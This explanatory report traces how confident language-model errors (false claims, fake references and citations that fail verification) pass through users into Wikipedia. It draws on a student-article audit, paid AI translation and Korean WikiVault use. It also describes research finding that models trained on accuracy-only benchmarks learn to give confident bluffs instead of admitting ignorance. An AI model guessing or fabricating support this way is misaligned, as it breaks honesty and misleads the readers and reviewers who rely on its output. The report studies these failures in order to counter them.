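# How well-meaning users pass confident AI errors into reference works, science and the courts

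## How a model's error reaches a reference work

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and then writes new text in reply to a question or instruction. Most of what these models write is accurate, but they sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Hallucinations are usually fluent, so they look much like the true sentences around them. People have copied them into encyclopedias, scientific papers and court filings, many apparently without knowing that anything was wrong.

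A contributor used AI to translate a Wikipedia article about the French royal family. The article cited a specific page of a book on aristocratic lineage, but editors who checked that page found no mention of French history, according to Holistic News' *Ghost in the Machine*. This was part of a wider episode in which contributors paid to translate Wikipedia articles had posted AI versions with swapped sources, new unsourced sentences, and paragraphs based on unrelated material, as 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reported. Paid translators may well have reason to hurry, but they have no obvious reason to plant a wrong page number.

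The error passed through five stages, and errors in science and the courts pass through the same ones. In production, the model writes a false claim or citation. In acceptance, a person believes it or does not check it. In submission, that person puts the text forward under their own name or account. In review, anyone whose role lets them stop the error, such as an editor, moderator, referee, opposing counsel or judge, has a chance to do so before or after publication. In reuse, which follows if the reviewer lets the error pass, other writers, websites and search engines repeat it.

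People can accept a model's error without believing it if they don't check it, and they often report not checking. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it. In their own online survey of ChatGPT users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 49% said hallucinations had not affected their trust, while 31% described a significant loss of trust. These are self-reports, which may differ from what people do in a particular case.

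Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, applies the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents to review. Each layer of defence has holes, and an error gets through when the holes line up. Shao lists budget, volume and ambiguity among the reasons gatekeepers miss subtle hallucinations. Once published, an error can also enter the training data of later models, which may then repeat it to other users.

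An audit of published pages covers only what survived review, while a laboratory experiment usually measures only whether people accept a model's output, so neither alone can show that the behaviour in the laboratory produced the published errors. Shao treats the idea that fluency and an authoritative tone make hallucinations persuasive as speculation that still needs testing.

### Good faith, fraud and carelessness

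A good-faith contributor submits a model's error without knowing it is false or meaning to deceive. A contributor commits fraud if they know the material is false or want readers to believe something the contributor does not. Carelessness is a separate matter because it concerns how much someone checked, not what they knew or intended. For example, a translator who never opens the cited book is careless but still acting in good faith if they believe the citation is correct.

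Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup look for AI-generated text on Wikipedia. Ilyas Lebleu, a founding member, told TechSpot that people add such text for three main reasons: self-promotion, deliberate hoaxing, and the mistaken belief that the text is accurate and constructive. Only the last is good faith by definition, but self-promotion can be in good faith too, since a person who asks a model for a flattering article about their company may believe every word of it.

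A published page doesn't show whether the person who posted it meant to deceive. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* described a Wikipedia article of more than 2,000 words about Amberlisihar, a fortress that never existed. The article had sections on the fortress's name, construction, sieges and restoration after a Russian bombardment in the First World War. Lebleu called it a hoax, which is the natural reading, but someone who asked a chatbot an innocent question and trusted the reply could have posted the same text.

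Sometimes it is unclear whether a model caused the error. In *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, the Wikipedia editor Polygnotus (2026) searched Wikipedia for the titles of the first 1,000 papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Hundreds of articles cited papers unrelated to their subjects. The article on the Arctic char, a fish, cited a paper on lorazepam and sexual disorders. Polygnotus blamed ChatGPT, but readers checked the editing history and found that someone had added one of these citations in 2019 and another in 2020, years before ChatGPT existed. One commenter suspected an older kind of automated account.

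A contributor's good faith nearly always has to be inferred from indirect evidence. The contributor may have had nothing to gain from the error, admitted it when asked, or left behind a mistake that any deliberate deceiver would have hidden. None of these signs is conclusive, and counts of errors in published work generally don't separate honest contributors from dishonest ones.

### Three kinds of error

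The simplest kind of error is the false claim, which is untrue no matter what source is cited for it. The sieges of Amberlisihar are an example. To catch a false claim, a reviewer has to know the subject or look the claim up.

A non-existent reference is a citation to a work that nobody published. The Amberlisihar article had these too, all neatly formatted. They are fairly easy to detect, because a search for the title finds nothing, and a researcher can automate that search across a whole scientific literature.

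In a failed verification, the citation leads to a real source that does not contain the claim. The page on the French royal family is an example. The claim may still be true, which makes this kind of error awkward to classify, but the citation misleads readers about what supports it. A reviewer who confirms only that the book exists will miss the error, because catching it requires reading the cited page. Failed verification may also be much more common than fake sources. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a post by the nonprofit Wiki Education, reports fake sources in only 7% of student articles with signs of AI use and failed verification in more than two-thirds. A milder form of the problem sometimes persists in newer models. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), criticizes the model for "invoking literature with only shallow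 contextual relevance".

### Why models state falsehoods with assurance

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, is the most developed attempt to explain why language models guess when they could decline to answer. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in the autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though it could have declined each time.

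A model's errors come partly from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid sentence with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given sentence is valid. Any model that writes can also be used to judge, by counting a sentence as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate in judging, less some correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays. When facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, a model can judge well and so write well. Birthdays follow no pattern, because nothing about a person's name reveals the date, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

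If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved an earlier version of this result, without the option of saying "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

Writers disagree about whether hallucination is built into the technology. Shao expects it to persist for as long as models work by predicting the next word. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem, whose proof does not depend on next-word prediction, rules out a model that imitates its training text faithfully and also makes no errors. Later training could in principle teach the model to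 decline to answer when it doesn't know.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' frequent failure to say "I don't know" when unsure to the way they are graded. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never scores worse, however unsure the model is. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A model tuned for such tests is like a student who fills in every blank on an exam, and a specific, confident bluff is the form of answer most likely to earn the point.

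Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. The instructions name a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Take t = 0.75. A wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, evidently a slip, since its own formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure and answers anyway can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to say that it does not know. Under ordinary grading the same guess would have been worth +0.6. With t = 0.5 the penalty is a single point, the guess is worth +0.2, and the model should answer.

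The proof's arithmetic is hard to dispute, and it shows what a model should do if its training rewards only the benchmark score. How closely any company's training fits that description is an empirical question.

### Calibration

The remedy works only if the model can estimate, at least roughly, how likely its answers are to be right. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The ten invented answers below illustrate a well-calibrated model.

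| Answers | Stated confidence | Number right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 80% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 6 to 10 | 40% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

This model is well calibrated but still gets four answers in ten wrong. Most of its errors are in answers it gives with low confidence, which helps a reader decide what to check. At a threshold of 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so the model should give the first five answers and withhold the rest, for 4 − 3 = 1 point. If it gave all ten, it would score 6 − 12 = −6. A second model that gave the same ten answers with 95% confidence in each would be equally accurate but badly calibrated, and its reader couldn't tell which four to doubt.

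The theorem's calibration concerns probabilities inside the model, which an ordinary user never sees. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which these probabilities closely matched accuracy after pretraining. They note that later training may weaken the match. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the confidence a model expresses in words tracks its accuracy.

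### How often current models hallucinate

A model's measured error rate depends heavily on the questions and on what the number of errors is divided by. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an independent test of factual recall, launched with 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, with zero meaning as many wrong answers as right ones. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged.

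When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored just above zero, with Claude 4.1 Opus first at 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, but only four of the 40 models listed scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The top score was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. The revision dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real gain is probably larger than the rise in scores. No comparable series goes back to 2024.

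Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, and the best current figures are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, then Carbon gets about 59 questions in a hundred right and about 5 wrong, and leaves the rest unanswered or partly answered. A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. In September the lowest, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

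A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5 came first for factual recall in June 2026, but *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked 15th on the component that concerns inventing facts. Anthropic similarly reported in its September 2026 system card, the technical report that a laboratory issues with a new model, that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

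Error rates are much lower on everyday questions, which are easier. According to AIgazine, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.2 system card that 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong on prompts that imitate ordinary ChatGPT conversations, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Because one response contains many claims, the share of responses with at least one major error was higher, at 5.8% for GPT-5.2, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5. Laboratories' own figures call for some caution. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the system card for OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations.

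Grading has changed somewhat too. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists AA-Omniscience as one of the nine tests now in the firm's main ranking of models, so a wrong guess now lowers a model's score on a widely watched leaderboard. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, and the penalty is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

A model with a lower error rate produces fewer errors, but its users also become less used to seeing them. If 5.8% of responses contain a major error and the errors are independent, a user has a 55% chance of reading ten responses without encountering one. Someone who spot-checks a few answers and finds them sound may correctly conclude that the model is usually right, and still submit a later one unread.

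## Student articles on Wikipedia: an audit of 3,078 pages

Wiki Education runs programmes that bring new contributors to Wikipedia, mostly university students in the United States and Canada who edit it as coursework. By its own count, it brings in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia. In the autumn of 2025, 6,410 students in 343 courses created 363 new articles and added 49,500 references, according to Wiki Education's *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program* (2026). Unlike most Wikipedia editors, these students have teachers and programme staff who can ask them where a sentence came from. They are also beginners working for a grade, so findings about them may not apply to experienced volunteers.

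### The audit

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Wiki Education's staff began spot-checking new editors' work, mainly to see whether the cited sources existed. In the first half of 2025, staff members Brianda Felix and Ian Ramjohn found more and more articles with signs of chatbot text, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Other editors can easily fix formatting, so the staff worried mainly about whether the content was accurate.

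Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, compared several AI-text detectors and chose Pangram, a commercial program that classifies a passage as written by a person or by a model. He ran it on all 3,078 new articles the programmes had produced since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%. None dated from before ChatGPT, and the flagged share rose from term to term.

About half the staff then spent a month of summer 2025 checking the 178 articles. They expected to find many non-existent references, but only 7% of the articles, about 12, had any. More than two-thirds, about 120, cited real and relevant sources but failed verification because those sources did not contain the cited information. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles. The staff would probably have passed most of these articles in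 their earlier spot-checks.

The clean-up probably took far longer than the writing. Staff moved recent articles back to sandboxes, which are practice pages outside the encyclopedia. They cut others to a few lines and proposed the worst for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of those proposals, although Wiki Education considered the articles' content entirely hallucinated.

### Why a quick review passes such a sentence

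In an invented example, a student's article on a nineteenth-century textile mill states, "By 1887 the mill employed about 140 people, most of them women from nearby farms," citing pages 88–90 of a university press's history of mills in the region. A reviewer finds the book in a library catalogue. Its author is a historian, and its index lists the mill at pages 88–90. The sentence is neutral in tone, the number is unremarkable, and many mills of the period employed women. The reviewer can check all this in a minute and find nothing wrong, but pages 88–90 describe the mill's construction and a fire in 1911, and contain nothing about its workers.

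Reading those three pages would show that the citation does not support the claim, but the mill could still have had 140 workers, and some other record might confirm it. To find out, the reviewer would have to do the research that the citation was supposed to represent. Wiki Education's staff found that most of the edits they reverted had seemed acceptable on a cursory reading.

Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a panel at which Ross said that editors have traditionally judged newcomers partly by whether their writing is coherent and shows familiarity with the subject. A model's text has both qualities even when its user knows nothing about the subject. Ross added that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a specific claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks down."

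*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises two studies that fit his description. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models and found that between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined a model that retrieves documents before it answers, and found that it can cite a passage for a statement it did not draw from that passage. A correctly formatted citation to a relevant work therefore does not prove that the model used the work to write the sentence.

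### What a flag from Pangram means

The audit covered only the articles that Pangram flagged, so its findings depend on Pangram's accuracy. The detector rarely mistakes finished human prose for AI text. Ross and three university researchers, Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert Cummings, ran student edits from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT through Pangram without giving it any dates, and it classified all of them as human. In a smaller test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts, some of which were Wikipedia-style pages. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports no false positives for a later version, Pangram 4.1, which detected 96.7% of fully AI-written documents.

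Pangram wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000, according to the South Korean news report *팬그램 CEO, 사람 글 오탐은 1만 건에 1건이지만 혼합 글은 65.17%만 맞혔다* (송, 2026). At that rate, 3,078 human-written articles would produce about 0.3 false flags. The version Ross used in 2025 may have been somewhat worse, but nearly all of the 178 articles very likely contained text from a model.

Pangram is much less accurate on texts that combine human and AI writing, such as a paragraph that a student drafts with a chatbot and then edits. The same report gives its accuracy on such texts as only 65.17%, and describes a warning from Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, that users should not take the results at face value. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) likewise found a much higher rate of false positives when Pangram's "mixed" label counted as AI use.

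The number of AI-written articles that Pangram missed is unknown. If it caught 96.7% of fully AI-written articles in 2025, and all 178 it flagged were fully AI-written, it missed only about six. It could have missed many more that students had partly written or reworded. Wiki Education says it has no good way to estimate these misses, and it is watching the spread of "humanizers", tools that disguise AI text.

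The AI-written articles that Pangram missed could also distort the finding on failed verification. Pangram does not check sources, but it more easily detects chatbot answers pasted unchanged, and students who paste them are presumably less likely to have opened the sources. Students who reworked the text may also have corrected some of the citations. The two-thirds figure covers only text that was still recognisable as AI-written, so the rate for all AI-assisted articles could be lower.

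In routine use, Pangram gave false positives on bibliographies and on outlines full of headings and fragments, so Wiki Education stopped sending alerts for those exercises and now extracts the plain prose before each check. In a handful of other cases, Pangram correctly flagged AI text that the student had not generated. The student had copied a section from an existing Wikipedia article to improve it, and someone else had put the AI text there. Wiki Education treats a flag as a reason to check the sources, not as proof of who wrote the text.

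### The intervention of autumn 2025

For the autumn 2025 term, Wiki Education added a training module whose main message was never to copy text from a chatbot into Wikipedia. The organization's course management software also began sending participants' edits, including those in sandboxes, to Pangram in near real time. Each flag triggered an automatic email to the participant and an alert to a member of staff. Some participants undid their own edits after getting the email, and teachers and other Wikipedia editors removed some of the rest. Staff reverted any flagged text that remained in live articles.

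The system produced 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, and 314 of them (22%) concerned live articles. Most of the others came from early exercises, such as choosing an article or outlining a contribution, so the warning often reached students before they had published anything. Of the 6,357 new editors in the autumn programmes, 217 (3%) had more than one alert. Only 5%, or roughly 320, had an alert for a live article, whereas Wiki Education had expected about 25%.

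Flagged text could return if the teacher, as an expert on the subject, attested that it was accurate and found the specific facts in the cited sources. Many teachers who did this concluded that chatbots could not write verifiable text for Wikipedia. By July 2026, students had to do the checking instead. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff remove flagged text from the live article and allow it back if the student can confirm every claim by quoting the source paragraph it summarises.

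The student with the invented mill article would have to look for a passage about the workforce on pages 88–90, and would not find one. Nobody has to prove who wrote the sentence to use this test, which helps when the detector is fallible and students dispute its results. The test would also catch a human writer's careless citation.

The July update also contains results from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Cummings and Ross. The share of student content that Pangram flagged was close to zero until the launch of ChatGPT, peaked in spring 2025, and fell to just above 10% once the intervention began. This figure is higher than the 5% above, probably because it includes drafts. It is also a share of content, while the 5% is a share of people. Wiki Education's posts appear to be the only published account of the team's findings so far, and they give few details of the method. Ross also has a stake in the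 results, since he chose the detector and built the alert system.

The programme has hardly changed in size. Wiki Education's *Reflections on Spring 2026* (2026) counts roughly 6,300 students in 344 courses, who created 401 new articles. Most teachers seem to accept the alerts. Of those who received any and answered the end-of-term survey, 87% rated them somewhat or very useful. At the panel described in the October update, Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said he had found some failure of verification in every flagged text from his courses. Wiki Education is introducing an exercise in which students take an article containing a past participant's flagged text, read the cited source and try to verify the claims.

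### Whether the intervention caused the fall

The timing supports Wiki Education's explanation. Flagged text had been increasing for more than two years, then dropped in the term when the training and alerts began. There is no obvious reason why students would have lost interest in chatbots that autumn.

However, the expected 25% is a projection from earlier terms, not a measurement of similar students who received no training or alerts. The rise might have levelled off anyway. Universities may have tightened their rules around the same time, and English Wikipedia had recently adopted a guideline against generating new articles with language models. The difference between 25% and 5% includes any effects of these factors as well as the effect of the intervention.

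A more serious possibility is that students learn to evade the detector. A student who gets an email about flagged text learns that a detector is checking their edits, and may then write the next paragraph themselves or reword the chatbot's paragraph until the emails stop. Either response lowers the number of flags, but a reworded paragraph keeps its unsupported citations. Wiki Education could distinguish the two by checking a random sample of unflagged articles against their sources, but it has not reported doing so. It could also estimate the effect of the alerts by randomly choosing some courses to start them a term later than others.

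There is stronger evidence that the alerts improved review than that they changed what students did. Flagged articles from earlier terms stayed online until the audit in the summer of 2025. In the autumn, staff learned of flagged text almost at once, and they report that all of the problematic content was removed.

### How often human-written claims fail verification

Hacker News commenters on *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* objected that failed verification has always been rampant on Wikipedia, and that an audit of flagged articles alone has no baseline. One suspected that people often write what they know about their field and look for plausible citations afterwards. Another had corrected the article on the Weierstrass function, a famous mathematical curve. An editor had written that the function is an outrage, based on a remark in the source that people would have considered something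 an outrage a hundred years ago.

The best available baseline is *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), in which Walden, Ricci and colleagues studied 1,485 English Wikipedia biographies. They took the sentences in the body of each article that cited a publicly accessible web source and used GPT-4o-mini to split them into single factual claims. The model then picked up to three sentences from the source as evidence for each claim and scored the support from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported). In the portion of the data they analysed, 26.5% of claims scored zero or below, which the researchers counted as unsupported. The abstract of the published version (2026) gives about 30%.

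We infer that people wrote these biographies. The articles come from a dataset that Barham, May and Van Durme (2025), in *MegaWika 2*, compiled from copies of Wikipedia, and some of the text could have been written after ChatGPT's release. But the subjects are notable people already used in earlier research, and most of their biographies probably existed before chatbots were common.

The rate of 26.5% may be too high. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was only moderate. Its instructions were also strict. For a claim about an English chef with poor eyesight, the source had to establish her nationality and profession as well as her eyesight. Annotators can also overlook evidence. For *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022) re-examined 136 Wikipedia citations for which crowd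 workers, who saw one passage from each source, had found no evidence. The researchers found full evidence in 30.2% of the sources, partial evidence in 18.2% and none in 41.3%. The rest were behind a paywall or had their evidence outside the extracted text, for example in a video.

Petroni and colleagues worked with a copy of Wikipedia from August 2019, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the failures they confirmed. In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had people judge claims from the same set. The cited sources fully supported 33.0% of sentences, partly supported 54.7% and did not support 12.3% at all. The researchers had removed easy cases and kept only 16.3% of the sentences, so the failure rate in ordinary articles should be lower. Still, the critics are right that the problem is old. Even Wikipedia's best articles contain mistakes of other kinds. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's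 best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT to look for an error in each day's featured article for a month and judged that it had found a valid one in 28 of 31.

The audit's two-thirds is a share of articles, whereas the 26.5% is a share of claims. Suppose an article makes five cited claims, each with an independent 26.5% chance of being unsupported. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.735⁵, or about 79%. If a single bad citation were enough for an article to fail, ordinary articles would fail more often than the ones Pangram flagged. Wiki Education does not say how many bad citations it took for an article to fail, so its headline figure cannot show that AI text is less verifiable than human text.

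In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed, which is better evidence. A sentence often contains several claims, so with three claims per sentence and the same 26.5% rate, about 60% of human-written sentences would contain at least one unsupported detail. But Wiki Education describes sentences whose information was absent from the source, and only 12.3% of sentences were that bad in Kamoi and colleagues' deliberately difficult sample. The flagged articles were probably much worse than ordinary ones, though nobody has measured by how much. The same staff could measure this by checking the flagged articles alongside an equal number of unflagged student articles, without knowing which were which.

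It is also unclear why the flagged articles did so badly. Wu and colleagues found that 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, which is close to the rate in Wikipedia biographies. Perhaps many students used a chatbot without search, or asked for the text first and the references later. Wiki Education does not report how the students produced the 178 articles.

Software that compares each claim with its source would work on both human and AI text. Petroni and colleagues built such a system in 2022 and tested it on citations that editors had already marked as failing, mixed with citations from featured articles. When it was set to catch 15% of the marked citations, about 90% of the citations it picked out were marked ones. Wikipedia's editors still have no standard tool for this. *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, an open request on Wikimedia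 Phabricator, the developers' task tracker, quotes the student audit as a reason to build one.

### Students who said they had written the text

When teachers tried to verify flagged work, many students swore they had written it themselves. Wiki Education does not say how many, or how any of these disputes ended. Some students may have lied, since many universities may penalize AI use. Others said they had only used Grammarly, a writing assistant, to correct their prose. In Wiki Education's experience, Grammarly's smallest corrections never trigger Pangram, but text from its more advanced writing features does. A student who accepted a series of rewritten sentences might sincerely regard the result as their own work.

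A few students may have been telling the truth, because Pangram had misjudged the text or it was already in the article. Others may have misremembered which ideas and sentences were theirs. Psychologists have run experiments with AI to test whether people make this mistake. The audit cannot separate these explanations because each case left only a flagged paragraph and a denial.

Wiki Education also asked students in seven classes to fill in an anonymous survey each time they used AI for the assignment. None of the 102 responses mentioned using it to draft text. Most described uses that the training permitted, such as finding sources or gaps in an article, and 87% called the tools helpful. Students who had pasted in a chatbot's paragraphs had little reason to fill in the survey, so it is weak evidence of how common that was.

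Good faith depends more on whether the student knew a sentence was false than on who wrote it. A student who lied to a teacher about using ChatGPT may still have believed every claim in the article, including those the cited sources did not support.

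## AI translation on Wikipedia and the rule of March 2026

The translation that misplaced a page reference on a French family came from the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using chatbots. About 80 OKA translators published 10,000 articles in three years, according to *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), an account by its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann. Translation should be safer than asking a chatbot to write an article from scratch, because the translator can compare the output with the original article and its sources.

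OKA did tell its translators to check the chatbots' suggestions. In a public spreadsheet quoted by 404 Media, it instructed them to paste an article's opening section into Gemini or ChatGPT and keep a suggestion only if it improved readability and preserved the meaning. They could change the content only after checking that the chatbot was right. OKA had earlier recommended Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, but switched after its own study found ChatGPT and Claude more accurate.

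Errors still got through. Lebleu, the WikiProject AI Cleanup member who had looked up the French family's page reference, spot-checked the first few translations on a list and found several errors, including the irrelevant paragraphs in the article on the French Senate election of 1879. Lebleu had not picked out suspicious articles, so such errors were probably not very rare, but a handful of articles is too few to estimate a rate. Other editors complained that many translators had very poor English and did not read through their work.

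### Pay, time and checking at OKA

An OKA job posting offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. Someone working the full 40 hours would earn about $2.30 an hour and have two to eight hours for each article. In late 2025, OKA studied 119 of its translations, which had taken 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each. The posting therefore seems to have expected faster work than the study recorded, unless the articles were short.

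Zimmermann says OKA pays by the hour and sets no quotas. He told 404 Media that some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the time spent, which he attributed to individual enthusiasm rather than pressure from OKA.

In the same study, translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publishing it. About three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems that the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. These corrections show that AI drafts need review, but the study tracked only the errors that OKA's translators corrected, so it doesn't measure how many they missed.

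Zimmermann also points out that editors flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for such problems. That figure is a minimum, because an editor can flag a wrong citation only after opening the source, and nobody seems to have done that for most of the articles.

In the most serious case, Zimmermann says, the translator had added content that was not in the original article, including a citation to an irrelevant page. He concludes that the main risk comes when translators edit and fill gaps, and that the AI draft made a bad decision easier to miss. He may well be right about that case, but this does not explain why other translations had swapped sources. OKA now tells translators to leave out any sentence whose claims they have not checked against a cited source. It is also testing a second model that compares each translation with the original, which could catch an added paragraph but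 not a false claim that was already in the original.

Wikipedia's editors restricted OKA's translators but did not ban the project. If a translator receives four correctly applied warnings within six months for content that fails verification, administrators will block them at the next failure without another warning. Editors may then delete the translator's work without checking each article, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. The rule works only if somebody finds five failures by the same person. It penalises individual contractors but leaves OKA free to set their pay and workload. Lebleu worried that uncertainty about translators' duties could overload people who lack employee protections.

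### WikiVault on Korean Wikipedia

*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach on Korean Wikipedia. A tool called WikiVault uses a language model to translate English Wikipedia articles into Korean while preserving their links, citations and templates. The editor sees both versions side by side and can revise the Korean one before publishing. A Korean Wikipedia editor developed WikiVault with funding and testing from Wikimedia Korea, an association that supports the site. It became available in May 2025, but editors had to switch it on in their settings. Its developers chose this obstacle to prevent a flood of articles. The software tags every WikiVault edit in the article's public history.

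In the first ten months, only 55 editors used WikiVault, but they created 7,607 articles with it, or 11.1% of all new articles. WikiVault edits supplied 27.0% of all added content, measured in bytes. Nearly 80% of the users had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried the tool. WikiVault can also draft an article from web search results, but about 99% of its identifiable use was for translation. One editor who tried drafting an article about a Korean stew this way found that the draft relied on blogs and columns unsuitable for Wikipedia, and had to look for sources again.

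WikiVault's users produced translations faster than the community could review them, and their own review standards varied. One editor compared the English article with both WikiVault's and Google Translate's versions before revising, while another usually published immediately and put the review on a personal to-do list. One interviewee counted 3,366 articles in Korean Wikipedia's category for unreviewed translations. Editors created a separate category for WikiVault articles and formed a team to work through them, but the backlog persisted. On 23 February 2026 they introduced a daily limit on each person's use. The editor who proposed the limit feared that someone would otherwise propose banning AI altogether.

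Song and colleagues matched 4,360 WikiVault articles with other articles that were created in the same week, covered the same broad topic and also had an English version, then compared how often editors removed text. In the week of creation, WikiVault articles were 13.6 percentage points more likely to have some text removed. The difference fell to 2.0 points a week later and was mostly below one point after that. They did not measure how many errors the translations contained, and this comparison is the closest they come to doing so.

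Some of that text may have been wrong, but authors may also have been tidying drafts they had published without reading. WikiVault articles were 68% longer at creation, which left more to cut. The matched articles could also contain chatbot text, since the researchers excluded only those edited with WikiVault. After twelve weeks the WikiVault articles were still 65% longer than the others, so most of the added text probably survived, which could mean that the translations were accurate or that nobody had checked them.

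Even a perfect translation can carry over an error from the original article. Walden and colleagues found that about a quarter of the cited claims in the English biographies they checked lacked support. Several Korean editors assumed that English Wikipedia's sources were sound, and one said that works held in libraries were often hard to get in Korea. A translator who trusts those citations copies the unsupported claims into a second language, where readers may find the sources even harder to check.

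### What separates the two projects

Experience is the most obvious difference. Most WikiVault users already knew Korean Wikipedia's rules well when they began, whereas some OKA translators apparently struggled with the language they were writing in. The Korean editors were also volunteers, so they lost no income by spending an extra evening on one article.

Speed explains less than one might expect. WikiVault's users created an average of 138 articles each in ten months, while OKA's 80 translators averaged 125 over three years. Individual output probably varied widely, and the hours worked are unknown, but the averages do not suggest that the Korean editors worked more slowly.

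The tags made review easier for Korean editors, who could list every WikiVault article, see the backlog growing, and limit the tool before anyone had to prove misconduct. The tags did not, however, give Korean Wikipedia more reviewers. OKA's translators disclosed on their user pages that they were paid, but an individual article did not necessarily show which passages came from a chatbot.

None of this shows that WikiVault's translations were more accurate than OKA's. Editors found OKA's errors by opening sources, but Song and colleagues did not check WikiVault's articles that way. They interviewed ten of the tool's users and no editors who had avoided it, and one of the paper's authors is a member of Wikimedia Korea. A fair comparison would take random articles from both projects and check each claim against both the original article and the cited source, ideally without telling the checkers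 which project each article came from.

### The guideline of March 2026

English Wikipedia's earlier guideline prohibited only using a language model to write a new article from scratch, so an editor could still paste a chatbot's paragraph into an existing article. In March 2026, editors closed that gap by adopting a guideline proposed by Lebleu. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). The guideline's central sentence, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), reads "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited".

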